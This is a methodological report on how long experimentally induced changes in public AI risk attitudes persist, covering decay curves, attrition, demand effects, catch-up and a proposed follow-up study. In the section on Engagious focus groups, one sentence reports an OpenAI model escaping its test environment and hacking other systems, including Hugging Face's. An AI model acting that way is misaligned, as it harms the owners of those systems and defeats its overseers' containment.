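# How long experimentally induced changes in AI risk attitudes last

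## How the lasting part of a persuasion effect is measured

A survey experiment on persuasion shows a message to some participants and compares their answers with those of participants who did not see it. Researchers have used such experiments to test whether an article, a video or a conversation makes people more worried about artificial intelligence (AI), or more willing to have governments regulate it. Participants usually answer some background questions, see the message and give their opinions in a single sitting of a few minutes, so these experiments measure only the immediate effect. An organisation considering paying for a video also needs to know how much of any increase in concern about AI remains a month later.

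A computer randomly assigns some participants to watch the video (the treated group) and the rest to watch nothing or something unrelated (the control group). Because the split is random, two large groups will start with nearly the same average opinions. The difference between their average answers afterwards is the treatment effect. When measured in the same sitting as the video, it is called the immediate effect, and it probably overstates what the video does in ordinary life, where nobody has to watch it. To find out what lasts, researchers invite everyone back for a follow-up wave, a later survey that repeats the questions but not the video. Both groups have lived through the same month by then, and on average they still differ only in whether they saw the video.

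### The retained share

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, divides the treatment effect at follow-up by the immediate effect to get the retained share. Suppose a treated group watches a video, a control group doesn't, and concern about AI is measured from 0 to 100. Right after the video, the treated group averages 46 and the control group 40, so the immediate effect is 6 points. A month later, the averages are 43 and 41. The effect has shrunk to 2 points, which is called decay, and the retained share is 2/6, or 33%.

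Researchers have often used the cruder test of whether the effect is still statistically significant at follow-up. Coppock cites an experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which a story about special interests raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later, the estimated effect was 0.41 points. Only about half the participants came back, so the later estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 0.71. Concluding that the effect "did not persist" would ignore the best available estimate, which is that 58% of it remained.

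An effect can decay even when a study detects no decay. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 participants, the retained share of the effect after 14 days was 1.02. But the 95% confidence interval for the loss reaches 0.091, so the true loss could have been close to half of the immediate effect of 0.187.

The retained share describes groups, not individuals. Suppose a message immediately moves half the participants by one point, but this effect later disappears, while the other half move by one point only after some days. The retained share is 100%, even though nobody who changed at first stayed changed. Coppock gives this case as a caveat. No experiment can rule it out, because no one can observe the same person both with and without the message.

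Coppock ran 18 experiments on political topics, surveyed participants again about ten days later, and found that an average of 44% of the initial effect remained. The figure was 58% for messages that mainly supplied new information and 18% for those that mainly brought something familiar to mind, such as a person's party loyalty. Coppock had sorted the messages by expected durability and registered the predictions in advance for ten of the experiments.

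### Two decay curves

A single follow-up gives one point on a curve, and a campaign may care about a date on which nobody ran a survey. Filling in the rest requires an assumption about the shape of the decay. The simplest is that the effect shrinks at a constant rate:

E(t) = E0 × 2^(-t/h)

Here E0 is the immediate effect, t is the time since the message, and h is the half-life, the time the effect takes to halve. With a half-life of ten days, an immediate effect of 6 points falls to 3 points after ten days, 1.5 after twenty and 0.75 after thirty.

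Alternatively, part of the effect fades and part of it stays:

E(t) = E0 × [f + (1 - f) × 2^(-t/h)]

The new term f is the floor, the fraction of the immediate effect that never disappears. The half-life now applies only to the remainder, 1 - f. If f is zero, this formula is the same as the first one.

| Days since the message | Constant rate, h = 10 days | Floor of one half, h = 2 days |
|---|---|---|
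| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 51.6% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 90 | 0.2% | 50.0% |

Researchers could hardly distinguish these two curves with a follow-up at ten days, but could easily do so with one at thirty. If half the effect remains at ten days and half still remains at thirty, the constant-rate curve is wrong, since it predicts that 12.5% will remain at thirty days. Coppock found nearly this pattern with newspaper opinion pieces, with 52.1% of the effect remaining at the first follow-up and 50.0% at the second. Coppock conjectures that this may be because people give a new argument too much weight when they first meet it, then soon give it less but still remember it. Two follow-ups within a month cannot show how long the remaining effect would last.

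The choice of curve matters most for long forecasts. In the invented example, a 6-point effect fell to 2 points after a month. If it keeps falling by two thirds each month, less than a hundredth of a point is left after six months. If the curve has a floor at 30% of the original effect, at least 1.8 points are left. Both curves pass through 2 points at one month, so the only follow-up survey can't distinguish between them.

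### Attrition

Attrition is the loss of participants between survey waves. If the same sorts of people drop out of both groups, the follow-up becomes less precise and less representative, but the comparison stays fair. The comparison becomes biased when the message influences who returns. Suppose the treated group's average of 43 in the example comes from half the group averaging 46 and the other half, whom the video never moved, averaging 40. If two-fifths of the unmoved half find the subject tiresome and ignore the second invitation, the average among those who return is 43.75. No one's opinion is any different, yet the estimated effect rises from 2 points to 2.75, and the retained share from 33% to 46%.

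Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, distinguish people who would answer only if treated from people who would answer only if untreated. Researchers cannot identify either kind, because each participant experiences only one condition. They can at least report how many participants dropped out of each group, but many do not. Of 131 experimental articles that Lo and colleagues checked in one specialist journal, 60% did not mention attrition.

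Dropout rates have differed between conditions in studies of conversations with AI. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an experiment on correcting misconceptions, 20.0% of participants who had a neutral conversation were missing after two months, compared with 11.2% of those whose conversation addressed their misconception and 8.0% of those who read a textbook passage. Those who left had started with about the same strength of belief as those who stayed. That is somewhat reassuring, but comparing beliefs from before the conversation cannot show whether people left because of how it went. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examined beliefs after the conversation and, in one of its two experiments, found some evidence that returning depended both on the assigned condition and on what participants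 believed when the conversation ended.

Researchers can partly correct for participants who drop out. In their other experiment, Costello and colleagues gave extra weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and their results held, although weighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers have recorded. Coppock calculates both the immediate and the later effect using only the people who came back, assuming that the message did not affect who returned. The most cautious method fills in each missing answer with the highest or lowest possible value. If one person in five is missing from each group in the invented example, the effect after a month could then lie anywhere between -18.4 and +21.6 points. Bounds this wide are no use for effects as small as those of most messages, and it is far better to keep participants in the study.

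### Demand effects

A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what the researcher wants and answer accordingly. Someone who has just watched a video about the dangers of AI can easily guess this. Suppose 2 of the 6 points in the example are a demand effect. If that effect has disappeared a month later, the real change fell from 4 points to 2, so the true retained share is 50% and the calculated 33% is too low. But participants may also remember what the researcher seemed to want and answer accordingly again. In that case the real change fell from 4 points to zero, and the true retained share is 0%.

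The evidence suggests that demand effects are usually small. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. On average this did not change the treatment effects, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis changed them only some of the time. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, encouraged participants in 11 standard tasks to please the researcher, and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

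But persuasion effects are also often small. If answers on the concern scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 points, half of the immediate effect in the example. A demand effect that hardly matters in a study of large differences could therefore distort a retained share.

### Small immediate effects

Every survey estimate contains some random error, and dividing by a small number magnifies it. Suppose a message has a true effect of 1 point immediately and half a point later, so the true retained share is 50%. If chance pushes the immediate estimate down to 0.25, the calculated share is 200%. If chance pushes it down to -0.5, the share is -100%, which is meaningless.

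Coppock's results show how imprecise the retained share can be when the immediate effect is unclear. In a replication that reminded participants of their ethnic or national identity, the retained share was 99%, but with a standard error of 114 percentage points, which is compatible with anything from a complete reversal of the effect to a tripling. An experiment on the minimum wage, with a much clearer immediate effect, gave 62% with a standard error of 6 points. For this reason, Coppock mostly chose experiments that had originally shown large effects, and then ran them again. Rerunning them matters because a researcher who follows up a message after seeing an unusually large immediate effect is likely to be dividing by a number inflated by chance, and so to report too low a share.

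### Catch-up

The treatment effect in the invented example shrank by 4 points. Three of these came from the treated group, which fell back from 46 to 43, and one came from catch-up by the control group, which rose from 40 to 41. In an extreme case, the treated group would stay at 46 while the control group rose to 44. The retained share would again be 33%, even though the treated group was no less worried than before.

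The clearest measurements come from education. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*, describe a trial in which researchers randomly assigned a preschool mathematics curriculum among 30 schools. At the end of preschool, pupils who received the curriculum were 0.63 standard deviations ahead of the control group. By the end of first grade, their lead had dropped to about 40% of that. Both groups kept learning, but the control group learned faster. Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, found that the effects of an early mathematics curriculum faded sooner at sites where pupils learned more in the following year.

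With AI, news coverage could have the same effect as the later schooling. Suppose an experiment shows people a video in which prominent AI developers warn that the technology could destroy humanity. If the same warnings reach the front pages three weeks later, the control group hears what the treated group already knew. Something like this may have happened in September 2026, when The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll taken after warnings from industry figures. Some audiences may also catch up more than others. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If news coverage caused that divergence, a message tested over the same period would have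 lost more of its measured effect among liberals as the control group caught up.

Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* argues that catch-up is not harmless, even though nobody has forgotten anything. The control group shows what would have happened to the treated group without the programme, so once the control group has caught up, the treated group is where it would have been anyway. By the same reasoning, a campaign video whose effect ends in catch-up made people concerned sooner, which may be valuable if a vote falls in the interval, but it did not add lasting concern. The reasoning fails if the video itself moved the control group, for instance because treated participants shared it with them, which is more likely in a classroom than among strangers in a national survey.

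### Surveys without a control group

A cheaper design surveys one group of people before the video, just after it and a month later, but it cannot separate the fading of the video's effect from the influence of other events. Suppose the group's average levels of concern are 40, 46 and 43. Half of the 6-point increase seems to have lasted, and this is correct if people who never saw the video stayed at 40 throughout. But if the news raised their average to 41, only 2 points of the video's effect remain, and if it raised their average to 43, none remain. If a month of reassuring news lowered their average to 37, all 6 points remain. The one-group survey would produce the same three averages in every case.

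Opinion on AI has changed enough within a year that a campaign surveying its audience before and after could mistake the general change for its own effect. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% of American adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% eleven months earlier. Among adults under 30, Gallup (2026) found that the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year.

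Even in a month without news, taking a survey can change people's later answers. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested whether help with fact-checking left people better at telling true claims from false ones a week later. In the American sample, participants in every condition, including the control group, improved on the claims they had already seen in the first wave. Having seen those claims before accounted for all of the apparent lasting benefit, which would have looked like an effect of the help if there had been no control group.

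## Tests of messages about AI extinction risk

Several groups have tested whether a video, an article or a talk raises people's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Average estimates usually rose, by between 1 and 11 percentage points. But every group collected its last responses straight after the message, so at best they measured the immediate effect.

### Rises within one sitting

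The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, ran 17 of these tests. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first ten, each with 50 American or Dutch residents recruited through the survey recruitment website Prolific. Each group saw one item, such as a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie or a 500-word explainer from Vox. Participants estimated the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the item. Across all 500 people, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. After seeing the item, 40% ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time.

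In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item, and added a question about how concerned they were.

| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points, approximate) | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN segment with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC item with Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
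| *The Economist* | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |

The two measures rank the items differently. The Fox News video raised extinction estimates as much as *The Economist* did, but it raised concern the least. Chance could account for much of this. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, two equally effective items tested on 50 people each would differ by more than 3 points about a third of the time. The average across the seven items, 7.6 points, is more reliable and is close to the 6.8 points of the first ten surveys.

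The research group AI Impacts found a much smaller rise in four polls of about 570 Americans in total, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, and answered again. In the main poll of 500 people, the average rose by about 1.3 points. One in five people raised their estimate, but 15% lowered it, so counting only the increases would greatly exaggerate the effect. The arguments were much shorter than most of the Observatory's videos and articles, which may partly explain the smaller rise. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did worse than most of the others at raising estimates, but participants found it among the most compelling.

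When AI Impacts printed counterarguments below the argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. This matters for how long an effect lasts, because someone who watches a video about extinction may well come across counterarguments in the following month. A survey taken straight after the video doesn't measure their effect.

At a public talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, estimates of AI risk rose about as much as in the Observatory's surveys, but from a far higher starting level. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public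 Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The survey question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, set no time limit, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. This wording and the audience's decision to attend a talk on a book with that title probably both raised the estimates.

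Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate the averages. A move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range therefore counts as a 20-point rise, even if the person's view changed only slightly. Of the attendees, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average for the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject rose by 12 points, while the average for the 10 self-described experts fell by 4, although only two of the experts changed their answers. Newcomers also have the most to learn from later news coverage, so a control group of newcomers could catch up with those who attended.

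Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. This is weak evidence, because a good speaker can make an audience feel sure temporarily. Of the 129 people who answered before the talk, 40 have no matching answer from later that evening. If some of them left because the talk did not convince them, the true rise was smaller than 6.4 points. The polling was anonymous and collected no contact details, so nobody could have measured how much of the change remained a month later.

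### The claim that half of the effect persists

Otto acknowledges that the first ten surveys did not test how long effects last, but adds that about half of such effects tend to persist, according to previous research. The summary does not name that research. It may be Coppock's, but this is a guess based on the similar averages (44% across the political experiments and about half for newspaper opinion pieces).

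If the claim holds for the Observatory's result, 3.4 of the 6.8 points would last. This assumes that the whole rise is a real change in belief, but the surveys had no control group, and part of the rise may be a demand effect.

It also assumes that an estimate of the chance of extinction fades at the same rate as an opinion about, say, the minimum wage. The estimate could fade more slowly, because Coppock found that new information lasted better than reminders of familiar things, and the message was new to most participants. In the Observatory's surveys of December 2022, only about 7% named AI among their top three extinction risks before seeing anything. The estimate could also fade faster, because few people ever need to give a probability of human extinction. Someone who gives 20% after a video may not remember the number a month later and may make up another one.

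Finally, if "about half" does come from Coppock, it covers only the first month. It was also measured on other topics, so it doesn't account for how quickly the public's knowledge of AI risk is changing. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who named AI among their top three extinction risks, without prompting, rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in 2026. These figures are rough, as they come from surveys of about 300 people, but a control group recruited at the start of 2026 would probably have changed its views considerably by the autumn.

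The Observatory's participants may have been especially likely to experience this. In a comment on Otto's summary, Peter Wildeford warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If catch-up has been stronger among liberals, as YouGov's polls suggest, the effect of a 2023 video would have faded more in such a sample than in a representative one.

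### Fear and hope against a control group

One test of AI risk messages did include a control group. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna Roniger, describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans were randomly assigned to the control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe if people misuse it or it gets out of control. The first covered only the dangers, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

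Participants then rated existential risk from AI on a scale of 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and estimated how likely an AI catastrophe was within 5 and 10 years. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. It cut the share of people answering 1 to a third of the control group's level, and raised the share answering 7 from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

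These are true treatment effects, but Roniger measured them only once, just after people finished reading. The articles might rank differently a month later. Roniger's analysis suggests that the fearful article worked mainly by frightening people, while the hopeful one raised support for regulation partly by convincing them that regulation would be effective. If the fear fades within a few days but the belief about regulation lasts, a campaign that chose the fearful article based on the first survey might have chosen wrongly. Readers of both articles also said they were more likely to look for information about AI risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months. It would have been useful to ask them six months later whether they had.

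Roniger advises caution about all of these results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each emotional tone, so something other than the tone could explain the differences.

Other studies also measured concern about AI, or support for slowing it down, in a single sitting. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones. *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* compares support for a pause before and after people saw the Observatory's items of April 2023. In a pilot by Wilson, 52% of people said a three-minute article had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic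 risks. Asking people how much an article changed their concern makes it especially obvious what answer the researcher hopes for.

### Tests of which messages people prefer

Two recent tests aimed to help campaigners choose between messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, led the work. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs ranked first among the themes and existential risk ranked last.

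This method gives only relative scores, since one message can score higher only if another scores lower. Participants did not estimate the chance of extinction before or after the test, so the results cannot show whether any message changed a belief or how long a change lasted. The message that people find least motivating could still raise their extinction estimates the most.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue about lasting effects, but from other evidence. They point out that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement, and that internet searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger that has never occurred. The argument has no comparison group, as nobody knows how many people would have searched without the warnings. Later events also count against part of it. The Existential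 Risk Observatory found a sharp rise in awareness during 2026, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how the possibility of extinction had become mainstream news by September. However, Trippenbach and colleagues were mainly concerned with mobilisation, and people may take in a warning without acting on it.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI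 company Hugging Face. Engagious judged that this had a sizeable persuasive effect, but published no figures for changes in belief. It had also rewritten other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not account for the whole effect.

The dials record people's reactions to each moment of a script, and the firm reports no later measurement. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, and many were horrified, so the story's effect relative to people who had not heard it could also shrink as those people learned about the incident from the news.

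### A study that would measure what lasts

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 and of the American Economic Association's trial registry found no experiment that asked people to estimate extinction risk again days or weeks after they received a message. The registry search was not exhaustive, and campaign groups may have unpublished results. The most similar registered trials concern the economy. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to study views on jobs, inequality and social mobility over eleven days in June 2026. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment that randomly assigns people to one of six short information modules or a control group. Researchers have remeasured the effect of expert comments about AI after four to seven days, but not on extinction estimates.

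A study could fill this gap using mostly existing methods. Participants would first estimate the risk of extinction from AI in a general survey, alongside unrelated questions. A few days later, a randomly chosen half would watch a video about that risk, while the other half would watch a video of the same length on another subject. Everyone would give their estimates again immediately afterwards, and then after one week, one month and three months. The later invitations would not mention the video.

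The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers need to detect. Suppose the immediate effect is 7 points, close to the Observatory's average, and 40% of it remains. The researchers must then detect 2.8 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where SD is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the effect to be detected. None of the tests described above supplies a standard deviation for extinction estimates. A possible stand-in comes from *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, in which one group's belief ratings after the conversation had a standard deviation of 24.6 points. With 25 points, the formula gives 1,250 people per group. Detecting the immediate effect of 7 points would take only 200,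 so a sample that is ample for the first survey can be far too small for the follow-up.

These 1,250 people must still be taking part in the last wave. If 30% drop out by then, which is more than the tutoring experiment lost in two months, the researchers must recruit about 3,570 people in total. They need far fewer if they adjust for each person's original estimate, because much of the variation in later answers comes from differences that existed before the video. If original and later answers correlate at 0.7, the required number falls by about half.

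| Standard deviation of answers | Total recruits, ignoring original estimates | Total recruits, using original estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2,290 | 1,170 |
| 25 points | 3,570 | 1,820 |
| 30 points | 5,140 | 2,620 |

A small pilot would show which row applies. The answers are likely to be lopsided. In the polls by AI Impacts, the average estimate was 24% but the median was only 11%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. If a few such people change their minds, the average can change a lot.

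The three follow-ups would help distinguish the two decay curves. Suppose 2.8 points remain after a month. If the effect shrinks at a constant rate, it should be about 5.7 points after one week and 0.4 after three months. If instead most of the loss happens in the first few days and the remaining effect is permanent, it should be close to 2.8 points at all three follow-ups. The standard error at the last follow-up would be about 1 point, so the study would have a reasonable chance of telling these patterns apart.

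However, it would estimate the retained share only roughly. With an estimate of 2.8 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 4.8 points, or 12% to 68% of the immediate effect, even if the immediate effect were known exactly. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side of 40% would take about 9,800 people per group at the last wave, or about 5,000 if the original estimates were taken into account.

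## Expert comments about AI, remeasured four to seven days later

The tests of extinction messages all ended on the day of the message, but an experiment on a related question measured opinions again four to seven days later. In February 2023, the political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv began a three-wave study, later published in the British Journal of Political Science, of whether Americans would accept algorithms making government decisions in place of officials. As part of a paid job, some participants read experts' comments about AI, while others read about fashion. The two groups' opinions still differed when they were measured again.

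The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first answered a survey that asked, among unrelated questions, whether they would support using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for various public decisions. Three days later they received an invitation to read eight expert comments and rate each from very negative to very positive. About a quarter of the workers read mostly favourable comments about AI, another quarter read mostly unfavourable ones, and the rest read predictions about fashion.

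The AI comments came from a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of more than 900 experts. One favourable comment suggested that AI might judge more consistently than humans, who get tired and emotional. An unfavourable one warned that a system can discriminate by race even without data on race, because it uses related facts such as living in a poor neighbourhood. Seven of the eight comments had the same tone and one had the opposite, which let the researchers check whether workers were paying attention. Workers also had to pick the comment they found most persuasive and explain why in their own words. Few people who come across an article about AI write about its best argument, and doing so may have helped the workers remember it.

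The final survey came four to seven days after the task. It appeared to come from a different employer, had a different design and did not mention the comments. This reduces demand effects, because workers who did not connect the survey with the earlier task had no reason to think its author wanted a particular view of AI. Some may have recognised the questions, but to know which answers were wanted they would also have had to guess the purpose of the comments. Two other results suggest that the comments changed views of AI in particular. The comments had no effect on opinions about background checks for gun buyers or quotas for women on company boards, and optimistic predictions about fashion did not make workers more favourable towards algorithms.

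### The effect at follow-up

Margalit and Raviv combined workers' support for algorithms in eight kinds of decisions into one index. At follow-up, workers who had read the positive comments scored 0.043 to 0.045 points higher on it than those who had read about fashion.

The index probably runs from 0 to 1, so the effect of 0.04 is about 4 points out of 100. Judging by the standard errors reported for other estimates, that is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The preregistration, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), based its planned sample size on an effect of about this size. The article calls the index standardized, which normally means that one point is one standard deviation, but a negligible effect of 0.04 standard deviations could not have been statistically significant at the 1% level, as this one was. With about 375 people in the positive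 group and 750 in the fashion group, such an effect would be about as large as its standard error, even after adjusting for workers' original answers.

The effects varied widely around the average, depending on the decision. Workers who had read positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who had read about fashion to say that an algorithm should decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who had read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Opinions also shifted on allocating food stamps and placing homeless shelters, but barely moved on granting parole or issuing restraining orders, where support for algorithms had been lowest to begin with. An effect on general attitudes may not extend to a particular policy, so a campaign seeking support for that policy should ask about it specifically.

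### Workers who did not return

Of the 2,375 workers invited to do the task, 1,502 (63%) completed the final survey. The researchers had allowed for losing 40% at each of the two later waves, which would have left 36%. Everyone received the same invitation, and workers learned which comments they would read only after accepting, so the comments cannot have put off those who ignored the invitation. The risk of bias comes from people who read the comments and then skipped the last survey.

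Margalit and Raviv filled in the missing workers' answers in two ways. They first used each worker's answer from the original survey, which assumes the comments had no lasting effect on that person. They then used the answer given right after the task, which assumes the whole effect lasted. Suppose four-fifths of the workers return and show an effect of 5 points, and the effect on the missing fifth was 10 points right after the task. The first method gives an overall effect of 4 points and the second gives 6. In the real data, the main findings held under both assumptions.

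These bounds are much narrower than worst-case bounds because they assume that missing workers did not later turn against the view they had read. That assumption seems reasonable for a set of short comments on a subject few people had strong opinions about. It would be riskier for a frightening video about extinction, which some viewers might later resent.

### Why the retained share is unknown

The main article reports the effect of the comments only at the last wave, so it doesn't show what share of the initial effect remained. It should be possible to calculate that share from the public data, because workers also answered some of the questions right after the task. But *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* specifies four questions at that point and eight in the final survey. Some decisions moved much more than others, so dividing the effect on one index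 by the effect on the other could be misleading. It would be better to use only the questions asked both times.

Even then, the estimated share of the effect that lasted might be too low. The employer who supplied the comments also asked the questions right after them, so participants could have given the answers they thought the employer wanted, inflating the immediate result more than the later one.

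The follow-up was also early. If an effect has a half-life of ten days, between 62% and 76% of it is left after four to seven days, so a clear effect within a week is compatible with very little a few weeks later. King's College London's press release, *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, says the final survey took place "weeks" after the task, which could make readers think the study showed a longer-lasting effect than it did.

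### Positive and negative comments

Positive comments had a stronger effect at follow-up than negative ones. They raised support among both the half of workers who had started out more favourable to algorithms and the half who had started out more sceptical. Negative comments lowered support among the favourable half but had little effect on the sceptical half. The findings were similar when Margalit and Raviv left out the most extreme tenth at each end, which suggests that the weak effect on sceptical workers was not just due to some having no room to move down the scale.

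A campaign about AI risk would mostly deliver bad news, so the weaker effect, that of the negative comments, is the more relevant one. The sceptical workers may already have known what these comments told them. The negative comments that workers most often chose as persuasive were about racial discrimination and judging individuals from group data, both familiar criticisms of algorithms by 2023. The idea that AI could cause human extinction was newer to most people at the time, so a warning about it might have told them more. It is also unclear whether the negative comments had a smaller effect from the start or one that faded faster by the final survey, though the immediate results would show which.

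The experiment also tested whether having an algorithm as a boss changes people's views on government use of algorithms. Before the task, workers learned that either an algorithm or someone in human resources had judged whether they were suited to a better-paid job. Some got that job and others did not, although the work turned out to be the same. Workers assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". But they supported algorithms in public policy as much as workers with a human boss did, whether or not they got the better-paid job.

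There was no effect right after the task either, so the later result doesn't show that an effect faded. Perhaps people don't connect a small disappointment at work with the question of who should allocate food stamps. If so, a campaign can't rely on people's own bad experiences with AI to make its effects last unless it explains the connection.

### Whether the public is still as open to persuasion

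Margalit and Raviv measured support for government use of algorithms, which differs from concern about AI risk or support for regulating AI companies. Someone could support using an algorithm to decide where street lights go and still think that advanced AI might kill everyone. ChatGPT had come out less than three months before the study began, and only 15% of participants were familiar with it. Most people have heard far more about AI since then, so they would probably learn less from eight short comments.

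At the start of the study, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in their support for algorithms. Margalit and Raviv suggest that this partly explains why people were so willing to update their views, and that this willingness may not last. Once parties take opposing positions, people may follow them and discount the evidence, as many did over climate change and vaccination.

Liberals and conservatives have since become somewhat divided on extinction risk. Liberals are now more worried in the YouGov polls and more receptive to industry leaders' warnings in Engagious' focus groups. This fits the prediction, but a gap between the groups' average opinions doesn't prove that either has stopped responding to information, because liberals may have seen more of it.

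An earlier survey suggests that people can be politically divided about automation and still be open to persuasion. In early 2019, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022, *The End of Work Feels Near*) questioned about 5,100 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany. Americans on the left were already more worried than those on the right about rising unemployment, by 0.2 standard deviations, and about unequal effects on different social groups, by 0.5. Political views mattered much less in Germany. After seeing reassuring evidence about jobs, Americans seemed to change their minds at least as much as Germans did. Most of the differences between the countries were too uncertain to show that Americans responded more, but there was no sign that politics had made them respond less.

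This doesn't rule out what Margalit and Raviv fear, because in 2019 neither party had made automation a central cause. Repeating their experiment now, with enough Democrats and Republicans to compare the effects, would test this directly. It would need a follow-up, since partisans might accept a message on the day and then lose the new belief after a week of hearing their own side's view.

### Delayed effects in experiments on automation and jobs

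Many experiments have tested how information about automation changes workers' opinions, but few have measured whether the effects last. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation within ten years. They then told some of them the average estimate for their occupation from an earlier survey. Workers who saw a figure at least 50 percentage points above their own guess wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher, and roughly doubled the universal basic income they considered right. They also became more likely to say they would join a union. The experiment took place in one online survey, so these are immediate effects.

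Bad news had most of the effect in Golin and Rauh's study, the reverse of what Margalit and Raviv found. This may be because Golin and Rauh told people about a threat to their own jobs, while the negative comments in Margalit and Raviv's experiment described harm to society. The timing may also explain the difference, since Golin and Rauh measured the effects immediately, and a fright about one's job could be strong that day and weak by the following week. Without a later survey, we can't know which explanation is right.

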